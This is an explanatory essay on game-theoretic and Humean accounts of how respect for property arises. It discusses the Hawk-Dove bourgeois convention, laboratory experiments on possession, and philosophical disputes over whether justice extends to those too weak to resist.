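In 2007 Gintis proposed that owners win because people are loss averse, meaning that they mind losing something more than failing to gain it. An owner will therefore fight harder than an intruder for the same thing, and an intruder who expects this will leave the owner alone. Like any extra value that a thing has for its owner, loss aversion favours the bourgeois rule from the start. But it may itself have evolved because owners usually kept what they defended, in which case it would strengthen respect for possession without explaining how that respect began.

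In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the American economist David Friedman argued that property rests on commitments that people recognise in one another. An owner known to resist every trespass, even when resisting does the owner more harm than the trespass would, will rarely have to resist. The commitment works only if both sides can tell when a trespass has occurred, so people commit to defending boundaries at focal points, such as a hedge or the edge of what someone already holds. This gives possession an advantage over vaguer claims, such as a claim to whatever one needs. Crawford quotes Friedman's remark that people succeed in creating conventions "because of, not in spite of," their limited rationality.

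Most versions of the Hawk-Dove game assume that everyone is an owner in half of their disputes. This is unrealistic where land is scarce and most people have none. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, let the chance of being the owner vary. If there are *n* plots for *N* people, and *g* = *n*/*N* is the number of plots per person, then in a large population a typical person is the owner in a fraction

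f = g/(1 + g)

of disputes. With one plot for every ten people, f is 1/11, or about 9%. The table gives average payoffs against people who follow the bourgeois rule, which Yee calls "Possessor", again for a prize of 4 and an injury costing 10.

| Strategy | Owner in half of disputes | Owner in 9% of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| **Possessor (bourgeois)** | 2 | 0.36 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 0.18 |
| **Hawk** | 0.5 | −2.36 |

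Scarcity makes everyone worse off, but Yee proves that following the rule is still the best choice for anyone with any chance of being the owner, provided that the harm from a fight outweighs the gain. In a second model, people who also trade their property do better than owners who never trade.

Yee's result is less reassuring than it looks because the model keeps the prize and the cost of fighting the same however scarce land becomes, while Grafen's desperado effect occurs because scarcity changes both. Yee also describes Possessor as the only evolutionarily stable strategy, but the model includes only Hawk, Dove and Possessor. The anti-bourgeois strategy would also be stable if it were included. The model therefore helps explain how respect for possession survives inequality, but not why people respect possession instead of following the opposite rule.

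### Correlated equilibrium and Lewis's test

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that the bourgeois rule is a correlated equilibrium, an idea the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a referee tosses a coin before each dispute and tells one player to play Hawk and the other to play Dove. The players are in a correlated equilibrium if neither can gain by ignoring the referee while the other obeys. A player told to play Hawk gets 4 by obeying and 2 by playing Dove. A player told to play Dove gets 0 by obeying and −3 by playing Hawk. Both therefore obey, and each averages 2 over many disputes. Ownership can replace the coin, under either the bourgeois or the anti-bourgeois rule.

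The bourgeois rule is still not a convention in Lewis's sense, because a retreating intruder would rather the owner did not conform. A comparison with a road junction shows the difference. The junction payoffs are Crawford's, and the Hawk-Dove payoffs are those used above.

| What happens | Your payoff at the junction | Your payoff in the Hawk-Dove game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other yields | 5 | 4 |
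| Only you yield | 3 | 0 |
| Both yield | 0 | 2 |
| Neither yields | −10 | −3 |

At the junction, a driver who has stopped wants the other to go, because if both wait, neither gets through. A rule of giving way to traffic from the right therefore passes Lewis's test. The two games rank their outcomes differently, although Crawford writes that the order is the same. A player who yields is better off at the junction if the other does not yield too, but worse off in the Hawk-Dove game, which is why the bourgeois rule fails the test.

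The rule still fails if people are owners as often as intruders. Someone who follows it averages 2 against others who follow it, 3 against someone who always plays Dove, and −1.5 against someone who always plays Hawk. He has reason to want others to be no more aggressive than the rule allows, but he would prefer them to be less aggressive.

Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, considers the criticism that Lewis's theory covers only situations without a conflict of interest, whereas most moral norms concern situations with one. He replies that conventions can emerge in those situations too. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf defined convention more broadly, as a correlated equilibrium that each person has a decisive reason to follow if he expects the others to, and that some would have reason to abandon if they expected something different. The bourgeois rule meets this definition.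 But the broader definition weakens Lewis's argument that conventions tend to become norms, because that argument relied on people wanting one another to conform.

### How a convention becomes a norm

Sugden found Hume's explanation of a rule's moral force, sympathy with the public interest, psychologically implausible, and based his own on resentment. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (Sugden, 2005), he argued that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if almost everyone in the community follows it, and if anyone who follows it has an interest in the people he deals with following it too. If the rule is also a convention, it is in each person's interest to follow it as long as the others do.

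Suppose everyone in the driftwood village follows the rule. A woman who leaves her neighbour's piles alone has done what he could reasonably expect of her. If he then takes her wood, she can complain that she accommodated him and he did not do the same for her. She can make this complaint even if the rule is not a good one. In a passage Crawford quotes, Sugden wrote that a convention becomes "a standard of fairness" once it is a norm, but that people seeing it as fair is not what makes it a norm.

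The payoffs in the Hawk-Dove game support only part of this argument. Someone who follows the bourgeois rule suffers when an intruder breaks it by fighting, but gains when an owner breaks it by giving way. Sugden's second condition therefore holds for theft but not for generosity. This matches ordinary attitudes, since people resent a neighbour who steals their firewood but not one who gives his own away.

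The American legal scholar Carol Rose argued that the Hawk-Dove game is the wrong model of property. As Crawford reports, she thought the essence of property is that people respect it even when nobody is defending it. Most people are not thieves and dislike those who are, so owners do not have to guard their things all the time. Crawford replies that resentment of people who fail to reciprocate can explain this. He adds that he is explaining why people condemn theft, not showing that they ought to.

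Crawford also accepts that the game does not describe everyone. A strong young man who wants to rob a frail octogenarian has no reason to fear a fight, so fighting is his best choice whatever the victim does. Crawford suggests that the young man might hold back if he realised that he will later meet bigger and more vicious people, which assumes that there are such people for him to meet. If he does not hold back, society needs the criminal law to deter him, and that requires a state strong enough to punish him.

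### Would ownership emerge?

*Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, a paper in *Philosophy of Science*, challenges the claim that respect for owners would emerge by itself. It uses dynamic networks, in which connections between individuals can change over time, depending partly on what has happened before. On these networks, anti-ownership behaviour usually emerges more readily than respect for owners. If ownership were simply one of two possible conventions, one would therefore expect many societies in which newcomers regularly displace owners.

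A defender of the convention theory can reply that the result depends on how the model represents learning and meeting. When Kokko and colleagues simulated animals competing for territories, respect for owners evolved far more often than its opposite. In disputes between people, loss aversion or familiar analogies could also favour the owner. But a defender who replies this way gives up the simplest version of the theory, and accepts that the stability of the bourgeois rule does not explain why it is so common and that the explanation must include other facts about people.

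In *The continuing evolution of ownership*, Hartley (2019) objects that first possession explains little about human ownership, because people seldom keep what they first acquire. Among the Netsilik of the Arctic, a hunter's meat-sharing partners receive 12 of the 14 portions of a seal. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the owner of the arrow that first hits an animal distributes the meat, even if someone else shot the arrow. In hierarchical societies, people hand over goods to those of higher status.

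In Hartley's model, people who obtain something can either resist demands for it or hand it over. First possession survives while

(1 − P)v > f + c,

where *v* is the value of the thing, *P* is the chance that the person demanding it would win a fight, *f* is the cost of fighting and *c* is the cost of obtaining the thing. Suppose *v* is 10, *f* is 3 and *c* is 2. Resisting is worthwhile if the person making demands wins 40% of fights, because 6 is greater than 5, but not if he wins 80%, because 2 is less than 5. People may still go on producing things and giving them up if they get enough in return, such as protection from other groups.

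Hartley's examples show that first possession is only one rule among several, but the others may still be conventions. The !Kung rule about arrows is as arbitrary as any of Hume's rules, and it settles who is in charge of the meat before anyone can quarrel over it. Possession also still matters after sharing, since a family may expect others not to take the portion it has received. The model raises a more serious problem where one side is much stronger, because it suggests that respect for possession can give way to tribute.

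### Is it property without law?

In *Much of the 'Economics of Property Rights' Devalues Property and Legal Rights* (Hodgson, 2015), the British economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues that theories like Sugden's are not about property. He reserves the word for rights that a legitimate legal authority recognises and enforces, and holds that without such rights there is only possession. Citing Gintis, he accepts that evolution may have given people possessive instincts, but he denies that those instincts amount to property.

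Hodgson anticipates the reply that this is only a dispute about words. He argues that calling mere possession a "right" hides what a right is. It also draws attention away from moral feelings and the readiness to obey an authority thought legitimate, which he considers important reasons why people respect property. Finally, it obscures why legal title matters to an economy. An owner with a registered title can use her house as security for a loan, which someone who merely occupies one usually cannot.

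The driftwood rule is an awkward case for this division. A man who has gone home for the night does not control the wood he left on the beach, and no court has given him a title to it. Hodgson allows for norms of possession where there is no state, so he could describe the case. But the rule resembles legal ownership more than the word "possession" suggests, because the villagers recognise a claim that survives the owner's absence and ends at a fixed time.

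Hodgson is more persuasive about large societies. He argues that custom relies on shared habits and understandings, which are not enough to sustain a complex body of law among strangers. Crawford largely agrees. Once people lend, lease and mortgage things, possession of a car no longer shows who owns it, so buyers need a register. Conventions may explain why people respect possession, but they cannot by themselves explain mortgages, trusts or patents.

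### Stable but unjust

A stable convention can still be very bad for some people. Crawford notes that people could settle disputes by sex or race, since both are usually visible and hard to fake. Suppose members of one group always give way to members of another. With the payoffs used above, those who give way get 0 from each such dispute. They would average 1.2 if there were no rule and everyone fought 40% of the time. Yet anyone who resists alone gets −3. Each of them therefore has a reason to follow a rule that leaves them worse off than no rule would, and they can escape only if many resist together or the law changes.

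Lindsay defends Hume's theory against the charge that it mistakes power for justice. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron had argued that bargaining between self-interested people might produce a stable balance of power, as in diplomacy, but not a sense of what is fair. Lindsay replies that once people rely on one another's restraint, someone who enjoys the resulting security while taking other people's things is free riding. Others can reasonably resent him even if they disagree about which distribution would be just. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who will never agree about justice can still agree to respect existing property.

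Critics also object that this protects the rich. Lindsay accepts that people should normally respect existing holdings, and says those who lose them can complain that they followed the rules in force at the time. But the theory allows taxes, social insurance and new rules for the future. Lindsay even thinks it supports some redistribution, because a convention is unlikely to last if many people own nothing and have no prospect of owning anything.

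Lindsay acknowledges that this defence has a limit, since the poor have little reason to respect the property of the rich if they gain almost nothing from the convention. This lets Lindsay reject the rule based on race, at least if the group that always gives way loses more than it gains from added security in its other dealings. But the same reasoning weakens the claim that property binds the strong. Someone who can protect his possessions without relying on others' restraint may gain nothing from the convention, and if so, he is not free riding when he breaks it.

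## Experiments on how people come to respect possession

Sugden argues that people can learn to respect possession without a law that makes them do so. This is hard to test in ordinary life because nearly everyone grows up under such laws. Economists have therefore run laboratory experiments in which people compete for things worth real money and no rule makes them respect possession.

Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman, in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011), tested whether people play the Hawk-Dove game as the theory predicts. Their players could switch between escalating and yielding at any time during a two-minute period. When all the players belonged to one population, they escalated about as often as in the mixed equilibrium. The experimenters then split the same players into two populations and matched each player with members of the other. Play moved towards one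 population escalating and the other yielding. People can therefore use a meaningless difference to avoid fights, but the experiment does not establish that they would use possession in this way or favour the possessor.

### Patches worth fighting for

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011), participants steered avatars around a virtual landscape. The avatars could gather food, which the participants later exchanged for cash, and could fight one another for it. Ten participants shared the landscape, according to *Mine and Thine* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2010), an earlier version of the paper. The food lay in patches in one condition and was spread evenly in the other. The avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a dispute when the food was patchy, but not when it was spread evenly, a condition in which costly fights were rare.

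The Hawk-Dove game suggests why. The value of winning, V, is large when a latecomer can take over a rich patch by driving the first arrival out, and small when food is everywhere and he can walk on to the next item. Without a convention, people escalate with probability V/C, where C is the loss from an injury. A convention that prevents all fights raises the average payoff by V²/(2C). If C is 10, this gain is 0.8 when V is 4 but only 0.05 when V is 1. Players whose food is evenly spread therefore have few fights to learn from and almost nothing to gain from a rule.

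Under the bourgeois rule the latecomer would always retreat, and the result falls short of that. Being first may also bring practical advantages in a fight, so the first arrival's higher chance of winning does not prove that latecomers were deferring to ownership.

### Possession against colour

Fabbri and colleagues removed any such advantage. They recruited 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, and put them in 79 groups of six. Over 30 rounds, each player met a randomly chosen member of the group and played a Hawk-Dove game for 50 tokens, worth €1. If one fought and the other yielded, the fighter got all 50 tokens and the other got none. If both fought, each lost 25, and if both yielded, each got 15. The instructions called the moves A and B and never mentioned property, possession, owners or intruders.

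If players ignored the differences between them, each would fight with probability 7/12. One would fight and the other would yield in about 49% of meetings, and each player would average 6.25 tokens a round (the paper gives 7.5, apparently by mistake). A rule that everyone followed would raise the average to 25.

Before each game, the experimenters created a difference between the two players in one of five ways. The table gives odds relative to the Labor treatment, estimated with a statistical model. A figure of 0.5 means that the odds of more pairs in a group following the rule were half those in Labor.

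| Treatment | What happens before the game | Odds of the bourgeois rule | Odds of the anti-bourgeois rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labor** | Whoever does better at a one-minute task gets the tokens | 1 | 1 |
| **Master Red** | Whoever finds a hidden code first gets a colour, but no tokens | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| **Treasure Trove** | Whoever finds a hidden code first gets the tokens | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| **Gift** | The computer gives one player the tokens at random | 0.68 | 1.23 |
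| **Lucky Red** | The computer gives each player a colour at random, but no tokens | 0.53 | 5.50 |

In Master Red, "owner" means the player who found the code. In Lucky Red, it means the player whose colour won more often in that group's first ten rounds. Only the Lucky Red figures differ significantly from Labor's at the 5% level, though the lower bourgeois figure for Gift comes close.

Players in the three treatments with possession (46 groups) settled on the bourgeois rule and never on the anti-bourgeois one, although individual intruders sometimes fought while the possessor yielded. If both rules had been equally likely, about half the groups would have adopted the anti-bourgeois rule. The tokens were worth the same to both players and neither had an advantage in a fight, so the preference for the possessor must have come from the players themselves.

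Merit also mattered, since finding the code worked almost as well when it earned only a colour as when it earned the tokens. Possession was therefore not essential. Merit seems to have made possessors more willing to fight more than it restrained intruders, as possessors fought more often in Labor than in Gift, while intruders fought about equally often in both. Fabbri and colleagues connect this with Locke's view that labour creates a claim, but there is only weak evidence that working for the tokens had more effect than finding them.

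Random colours did little to help players coordinate. A clear rule based on colour emerged in only one of the 15 Lucky Red groups. Yet in an experiment published in 2002, Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis found that arbitrary colour labels could divide Hawk-Dove players into an advantaged group, which tended to fight, and a disadvantaged group, which tended to yield. The results may differ because the computer drew new colours in every round of Lucky Red, so players never had a lasting colour. Crawford warned that a society could settle disputes by sex or race, and the 2002 experiment produced a similar outcome in the laboratory.

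Earlier versions of the Rome study also examined inequality. Fabbri and Rizzolli (2016), in *Being Bourgeois. The Emergence of Private Property in the Lab*, reported that groups with random colours earned about as much in total as groups with possession, but divided it much less equally. In a 2019 version, Fabbri and colleagues described the outcome without merit or possession as a "bullying" equilibrium. Possession may therefore have helped these players more by letting them take turns at winning than by preventing fights. That benefit depends on everyone being the possessor reasonably often, as happened here because the computer handed out the tokens at random.

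### Hunters who could talk

Players in these Hawk-Dove games could not discuss what the rule should be. In 2010 Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson published an experiment in which people could both talk and steal. Wilson (2015) explains in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* that it adapted an earlier study of trade, whose software had stopped anyone from interfering with what others produced or consumed. The new version removed that protection from eight people who each produced red and blue goods. Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) call the result "rampant disorder" in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*. Being able to talk was evidently not enough to make people respect one another's goods.

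The 2012 study was based on the history of whaling. British whalers off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, and followed a rule called "fast-fish, loose-fish". A whale belonged to a boat while it was attached to the boat's line, and anyone could take it if it broke free. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which could drag an attached boat under water. They developed the rule "iron holds the whale", under which the first harpooner kept his claim to a whale that broke free, as long as he kept chasing it. The American legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued in 1989 that each community adopted the rule that wasted least in its own conditions, without a state to enforce it.

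Wilson and colleagues tested this with 144 students in 24 groups of six, who hunted circles on a screen without being told that the circles stood for whales. A whole circle was worth $1, and a line to catch it cost 10 cents. For 20 cents, a player could buy a line that also dyed the circle in her own colour. The dye was useful only if others respected a claim to an escaped circle. If two players caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents disappeared. Players hunted in pairs for 13 periods and then in sixes for another 13, with time to chat after each hunt.

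Players could profit by interfering with another player's catch. When someone had hooked a slow circle for the first time, a second player who threw a line at it could expect to gain about 29 cents after paying for the line. The first player could expect to lose about 51 cents, ignoring any later attempts. Because the intruder gained even if the owner held on, the game was closer to Hobbes's prisoner's dilemma than to Hawk-Dove. Any restraint had to come from the players' concern for later periods or for one another. Wilson and colleagues accept that either whaling rule is unstable if members break it or unruly outsiders arrive.

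Six groups hunted slow circles, modelled on right whales. In the last six periods, three of these groups averaged 1.8 wasteful strikes per period on circles that someone else had hooked, while the other three averaged 8.0. In each of the three groups with fewer wasteful strikes, someone had proposed the fast-fish, loose-fish rule in the chat soon after the pairs merged. One player suggested "first tagged first served" and then asked for "no pirates". A different group agreed to steal only from a player called Green, who had broken their agreement. This resembles Hume's small society, where neighbours notice who breaks the rule and turn against him.

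Another six groups hunted circles that were modelled on sperm whales and so were faster and harder to catch. Ellickson's theory implied that these groups would prefer "iron holds the whale", but all six used fast-fish, loose-fish more often. They averaged 4.3 wasteful strikes per period, after an adjustment for the extra throws that fast circles required.

For the remaining 12 groups, the experimenters brought in 12 people at a time and secretly sorted them after the paired stage. The three pairs that had interfered least with each other's catches formed a "civil" group, and the other three formed a "rude" one. Over the last six periods with slow circles, civil groups averaged 9.3 wasteful strikes in total and rude groups averaged 29.3. With six groups of each kind, this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Five of the six civil groups relied mainly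 on fast-fish, loose-fish. When the circles sped up without warning, order began to break down in some civil groups, but they did not switch to the other rule in the remaining 13 periods.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that property needs both suitable conditions and people who are civil-minded from the start. Their sorting does not quite establish the second point, because it grouped people by how they had behaved with a partner over several periods. Some pairs may have been no kinder than others but luckier in finding a rule that worked. In one of the orderly groups, the player who proposed the rule said that he and his partner had already tried it. One rude group also became orderly, cutting its wasteful strikes from 12 in its first period together to one in the last period with slow circles.

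### What the players already knew

The participants in these experiments already had the idea of property. The instructions for the whaling experiment were neutral, but players compared the game to fishing, catching butterflies and hunting Easter eggs, and accused one another of stealing. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people supply a context from their own lives. Fabbri and colleagues accept that possession may be "culturally loaded" in a way that colours are not, and that their students could have been brought up to favour the possessor.

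Evidence from West Africa confirms that institutions outside the laboratory affect how people play such games. *The Virtuous Cycle of Property*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Fabbri, studied a land reform assigned to villages at random. People in villages with formal land rights were more willing to respect others' property in an experimental game, even though the law had no role in the game. Fabbri et al. (2024) report that the villages were in Benin and that the players in that game came from the same village.

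In *Thou shalt not steal*, Faillo et al. (2018) tried to remove social pressure by having some participants bring their own property to the laboratory and letting others take from them under strict anonymity. Respect for property was low, but people took less than pure self-interest predicts, and they took less when the owner had worked for the thing. Since the owners could not retaliate, fear of a fight cannot explain this restraint, though moral training or sympathy could.

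Fabbri and colleagues cite studies of young children as evidence that respect for possession is partly innate. The journal article *Primacy of property or the subordination of property rights* argues instead that nobody is born knowing what "not yours" means and every child has to learn it. A child might be born inclined to defend what she holds but still have to learn to leave other people's things alone. Experiments on students cannot separate innate inclinations from learned ones.

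The experiments can still show when people apply a rule they already know. Upbringing alone does not explain why first arrivals did better where food was patchy than where it was even, or why groups hunting the same circles ended up so differently. The results also fit Sugden's suggestion that people extend familiar rules, such as "first come, first served", to new situations. But they reveal much less about how respect for possession began among people who had no such rule to extend.

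### Property as a moral custom

Wilson came to doubt that games could explain property at all. He argues in his 2015 article that economists describe property as a set of benefits and costs and leave out what makes it a right. One economist defined an economic property right as a person's ability to consume a good. Wilson replies that a thug who hits him and takes his bag has that ability too.

Wilson's alternative begins with a shared sense of what is right, most of which people cannot put into words. Few people could list every rule of polite conversation, but they can recognise a bore and say what he did wrong. He thinks rules of property arise in the same way, when someone does something that others see as wrong. In one civil group, Green dyed a circle that then escaped, and Teal caught it. Green demanded half, and Teal replied that Green had lost it. Both probably thought stealing was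 wrong, but they disagreed about whether this was stealing.

Wilson developed this view in his book *The Property Species* (2020), which treats property as a custom found in all human communities and in no other animal. In an interview for the Federalist Society's *Book Review*, he accepted that all animals try to acquire things. His manuscript *The Meaning of Property in Things* (2018) ties the human custom to symbolic thought, tool-making and the claim "This is mine!" On this view, a butterfly that keeps its patch of sunlight has possession but not property, even if intruders reliably retreat.

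The whaling experiment gives Wilson some support. Groups with identical payoffs developed very different practices, and players spoke of stealing before they had agreed on a rule. However, game theory also allows identical groups to reach different outcomes. Players who argued for restraint often pointed out that everyone earned less money when they fought over a circle. Hume's account allows for both self-interest and moral feeling.

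Wilson is more persuasive in arguing that payoffs leave out the sense that taking something is wrong. An intruder who retreats only because the owner will fight has no reason to hold back once that danger is gone. But the people in Faillo's experiment showed some restraint even though the owners could do nothing to them.

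## Those too weak to resist: Hume's passage of 1751 and the dispute over it

In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined creatures who live among human beings and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist or retaliate. He thought people would have a duty to treat them gently, but that the creatures could own nothing that people wanted for themselves. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a fair account of what the strong owe the weak or a sign that his theory has gone wrong.

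### The argument

Hume had already argued that justice lapses where it is useless, as in a famine or among ruffians. His new case keeps ordinary scarcity and ordinary selfishness, and changes only the balance of power. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The rules of property bind people only where keeping them is useful.
2. Leaving someone's possessions alone is useful only if taking them would have some bad consequence.
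3. These creatures could never make people "feel the effects of their resentment", so taking from them has no bad consequence.
4. Leaving their possessions alone is therefore useless.
5. People therefore owe them no justice, and the creatures have no property that people must respect.

The creatures keep what they have only if people let them. The "laws of humanity" still require people to treat them gently, because that duty does not depend on what the creatures can do in return.

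The second step is the weakest. Hume said in the same section that justice rests on its usefulness to the public. A rule protecting the creatures would be very useful to them, so the step works only if they are not part of the public. Hume excluded them, arguing that a relation of command and obedience is not a society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Someone who thinks the creatures are members of society can accept that justice depends on usefulness and still reject his conclusion.

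The condition in the third step is much more extreme than being weaker, because Hume's creatures cannot resist at all and can never retaliate. A sleeping man cannot defend his purse, but he can retaliate once he wakes. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, remarks that hardly any society lets people's claims lapse while they sleep.

Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that justice requires interdependence, where people can gain from one another, and that physical strength has little to do with it. Many animals are at least as strong as people, yet Hume put animals in the same position as the creatures. Soon after the passage, he also described the opposite extreme, in which human beings are so self-sufficient that each could survive and even reproduce alone. They would have no more use for justice than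 for conversation.

Cruise's reading explains the self-sufficient people well but fits the creatures less well. Creatures that obey every command can be very useful. *Hume on Resentment* describes them as a class of slaves, and a slave's labour is valuable to his master but does not protect him, because the master can take it by force. The creatures have no way to make anyone worse off for mistreating them, whether by fighting, taking revenge later or withholding something that nobody can force from them. The condition that best fits Hume's text is therefore having some power to do this. Hume did not say how much power is enough, and later theorists tried to calculate it.

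Cruise reports that Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought the argument was circular, because to resent something is to feel wronged by it. Creatures that feel resentment must then already have an idea of justice, so Hume cannot use resentment to explain where justice comes from. But Hume's argument still works if "resentment" means only a readiness to hit back, which Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators had without any idea of justice.

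### When the owners are the weaker party

Hume wrote as one of the strong. In his passage, "we" covet things and the creatures give them up. But his premises include nothing about the human species or who arrived first, so the argument works just as well with the roles reversed. Suppose the weaker party was there first, with fields, houses and settled rules about who owns them, and a far stronger newcomer arrives whom they cannot hurt. Their rules are still useful and binding among themselves. But they have no property that the newcomer must respect, because occupation and long possession create titles only within a convention, and the newcomer has no reason to join theirs.

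The owners could still appeal to humanity, but that protection is weaker too. In Hume's theory, humanity depends on sympathy, which works best between beings who resemble each other. A human master will probably feel something for a creature that reasons and suffers, but a newcomer with a very different mind might feel nothing. Cruise explains that for Hume, people are morally obliged to do something if neglecting it would attract disapproval from an impartial point of view. By that standard, the owners could be right to condemn the newcomer, but their condemnation might not change what it did.

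Elsewhere in the section, Hume considered a civilised nation at war with "barbarians" who observe no rules of war. He thought the civilised side must then drop those rules too. These enemies are dangerous, and the rules lapse because the enemies will not show restraint in return. The weak owners gladly would, but a newcomer they cannot harm gains nothing from their restraint.

Hume also supposed that an infinitely intelligent being who governed the world directly could give the largest possessions to the most virtuous. Human rulers cannot do this because merit is obscure and everyone overrates his own. A very intelligent newcomer might therefore see the owners' rules as a poor substitute for its own judgement. Hume allowed that such a being might use its power wisely, but owners who doubted this could not hold it to their rules.

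### Animals, Indians and women

Hume compared the imaginary creatures with three real groups. He thought animals were plainly in the same position. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were in that position too, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he said, men had reduced women to something like slavery and allowed them no property. He thought men acting together were strong enough to keep up this tyranny anywhere, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" through charm and persuasion, and so to share men's rights.

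Hume's word "imagine" suggests that Europeans were wrong about the Indians. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, notes that because Hume said no more about the case, it is hard to know how he would have shown that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. One answer suggested by Hume's argument is that the Indians could resist, and often did. But this makes the injustice depend on their ability to resist, so a conquest complete enough to end all resistance would also end the injustice.

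Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the three cases as a scale of how far each group can make the powerful feel its resentment, with animals near the bottom, Indians in the middle and women near the top. Limongi argues that no real group is completely unable to do this, because people catch the feelings of those they live among. Hume also described the boundaries of justice expanding from a single family to several families, and then to separate societies that find it useful to deal with one another.

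Sympathy cannot explain everything that Limongi uses it to explain, because sharing someone's distress is different from suffering the effects of their anger. A master may feel sorry for a slave and still keep him enslaved. Limongi accepts that such feelings may not be enough to stop the strong from leaving the weak out of their agreements.

Hume's remark about women introduces a different source of power, the ability of the weak to divide the strong. He thought men could maintain their tyranny only "when united", and each man may want the goodwill of the women he lives with. Limongi emphasises that women in this account win their place rather than receive it as a gift. In another essay, Hume told a story about Scythian women who found the men drunk, chained them and put out their eyes. He blamed men for such struggles, since tyrants produce rebels.

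Hume was too optimistic about women's position in Britain. Under English common law, a wife's money and movable goods generally became her husband's until Parliament changed the rule in Acts of 1870 and 1882. Charm and persuasion within marriages had not ended the rule in the more than a century since Hume wrote. The Parliament that changed it was all male, and although women had campaigned for the change, they could not yet vote in parliamentary elections to force it.

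### Where mutual advantage stops

Many of Hume's readers see him as an early defender of justice as mutual advantage. On this view, the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would accept because each does better when everyone follows them than when nobody does. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who had interpreted Hume as a contract theorist in 1979, developed his own version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In a passage that Sugden quotes, he accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutuality.

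Van Schoelandt cites the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's explanation that these groups are not parties to Gauthier's agreement because they offer others nothing that others could not get without their consent. The same is true of the slave, whose labour is valuable but gives him nothing to bargain with. Gauthier advised readers whose intuitions conflicted with the theory to trust the theory.

Gauthier's position is consistent, but mutual advantage alone may not support it. Peter Vanderschraaf, whose broad definition of convention covers the bourgeois rule, objects that Gauthier's bargainers already have property rights before they begin to bargain. Eriksson (2022) quotes him in *Sharing with the vulnerable* as saying that Gauthier has in effect brought in natural rights like Locke's. If so, Gauthier's theory can protect a weak owner's field, but it does so by assuming a right that the convention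 theory was supposed to explain.

The British philosopher Brian Barry, in 1989, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in 2006, drew the opposite conclusion from the same passage. They thought that a theory which offers the weak no justice must be wrong, because one of the main purposes of justice is to protect the weak from the strong, and a great difference in power makes justice more urgent. According to Limongi, Nussbaum traced the fault to the social contract tradition, which imagines an agreement between equals and so leaves out animals, disabled people and poor nations. She recognised that Hume was not a contract theorist, but thought he shared the assumption that justice is cooperation between equals.

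This objection is powerful if Hume meant to say what people ought to do for one another, but it does not refute an explanation of how property began. People may well have developed the first rules only with neighbours who could hurt them, however unfair that was to everyone else.

### Humanity instead of justice

Sugden argues that Hume was explaining why people feel certain obligations, and that his critics expect him to answer an older question, Plato's "What is justice?" In Hume's vocabulary, justice covers stable possession, transfer by consent and keeping promises. A father's duty to look after his children falls under the virtue of humanity, and Sugden thinks Hume considered it as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Hume also wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to share his surplus with people in need. English law at the time required parishes to support the destitute, so duties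 of humanity could have legal force.

This reply answers some of the worst charges. Cruise discusses the philosopher Allen Buchanan's worry that a theory like Gauthier's would let people test bullets on those who contribute nothing. Hume's laws of humanity forbid that as firmly as any rule of justice would, but they help owners less. A disabled person who needs food can get it through someone else's duty to be kind, but a farmer who wants to keep her field needs others to leave it alone even when they would rather use it themselves. The creatures in Hume's example lack that protection and must instantly give up whatever people covet.

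Ridge (2011), in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, argues that Hume's best reply to the usual objections raises a new one, because it commits him to an "odious form of paternalism". This charge is serious because a strong party that owes the weak kindness but need not respect their property can move them to better land whenever it thinks the move would do them good. Ownership would let the weak refuse, even if refusing were a mistake.

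Other readers deny that Hume made justice depend on mutual advantage. According to Limongi, Arthur Kuflik argued in 1998 that cooperation in Hume's theory rests on more than self-interest. In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Hope (2010) argues against Barry and Nussbaum that mutual advantage is not among Hume's conditions for justice to apply. The *Enquiry* gives this reading some support, because it bases the merit of justice on public usefulness and treats concern for other people as a natural motive. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the passage itself, where Hume says justice would be useless because "no inconvenience ever results" from using such power. He can only mean inconvenience to the powerful, since the creatures do suffer from its use.

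### A convention that includes the weak

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) and his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), Vanderschraaf tried to show that self-interested people could have a convention that protects those who contribute nothing. He argued that the usual objection assumes only contributors can share in the benefits of cooperation. The rules of a mutually advantageous system must punish people who could contribute but refuse, but they need not exclude people who cannot contribute.

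His model, which Eriksson describes, is a game people play repeatedly with changing partners. In each round a person may be a provider, who produces a good, or a recipient, who may be active or inactive. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer, which destroys the good for both of them, while an inactive recipient can do nothing. People take these roles at random, so a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in a later one.

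Providers are supposed to offer half to every innocent recipient, active or not. Anyone who offers an innocent person less becomes guilty. Other providers then give him nothing, and active recipients reject his offers, however generous, so others punish a greedy provider even when his inactive recipient cannot. Vanderschraaf found that this general sharing can make everyone better off than sharing only with active recipients, because each person is sometimes inactive. Even someone who meets only inactive recipients when he provides does better under general sharing if he is inactive himself more than about 29% of the time.

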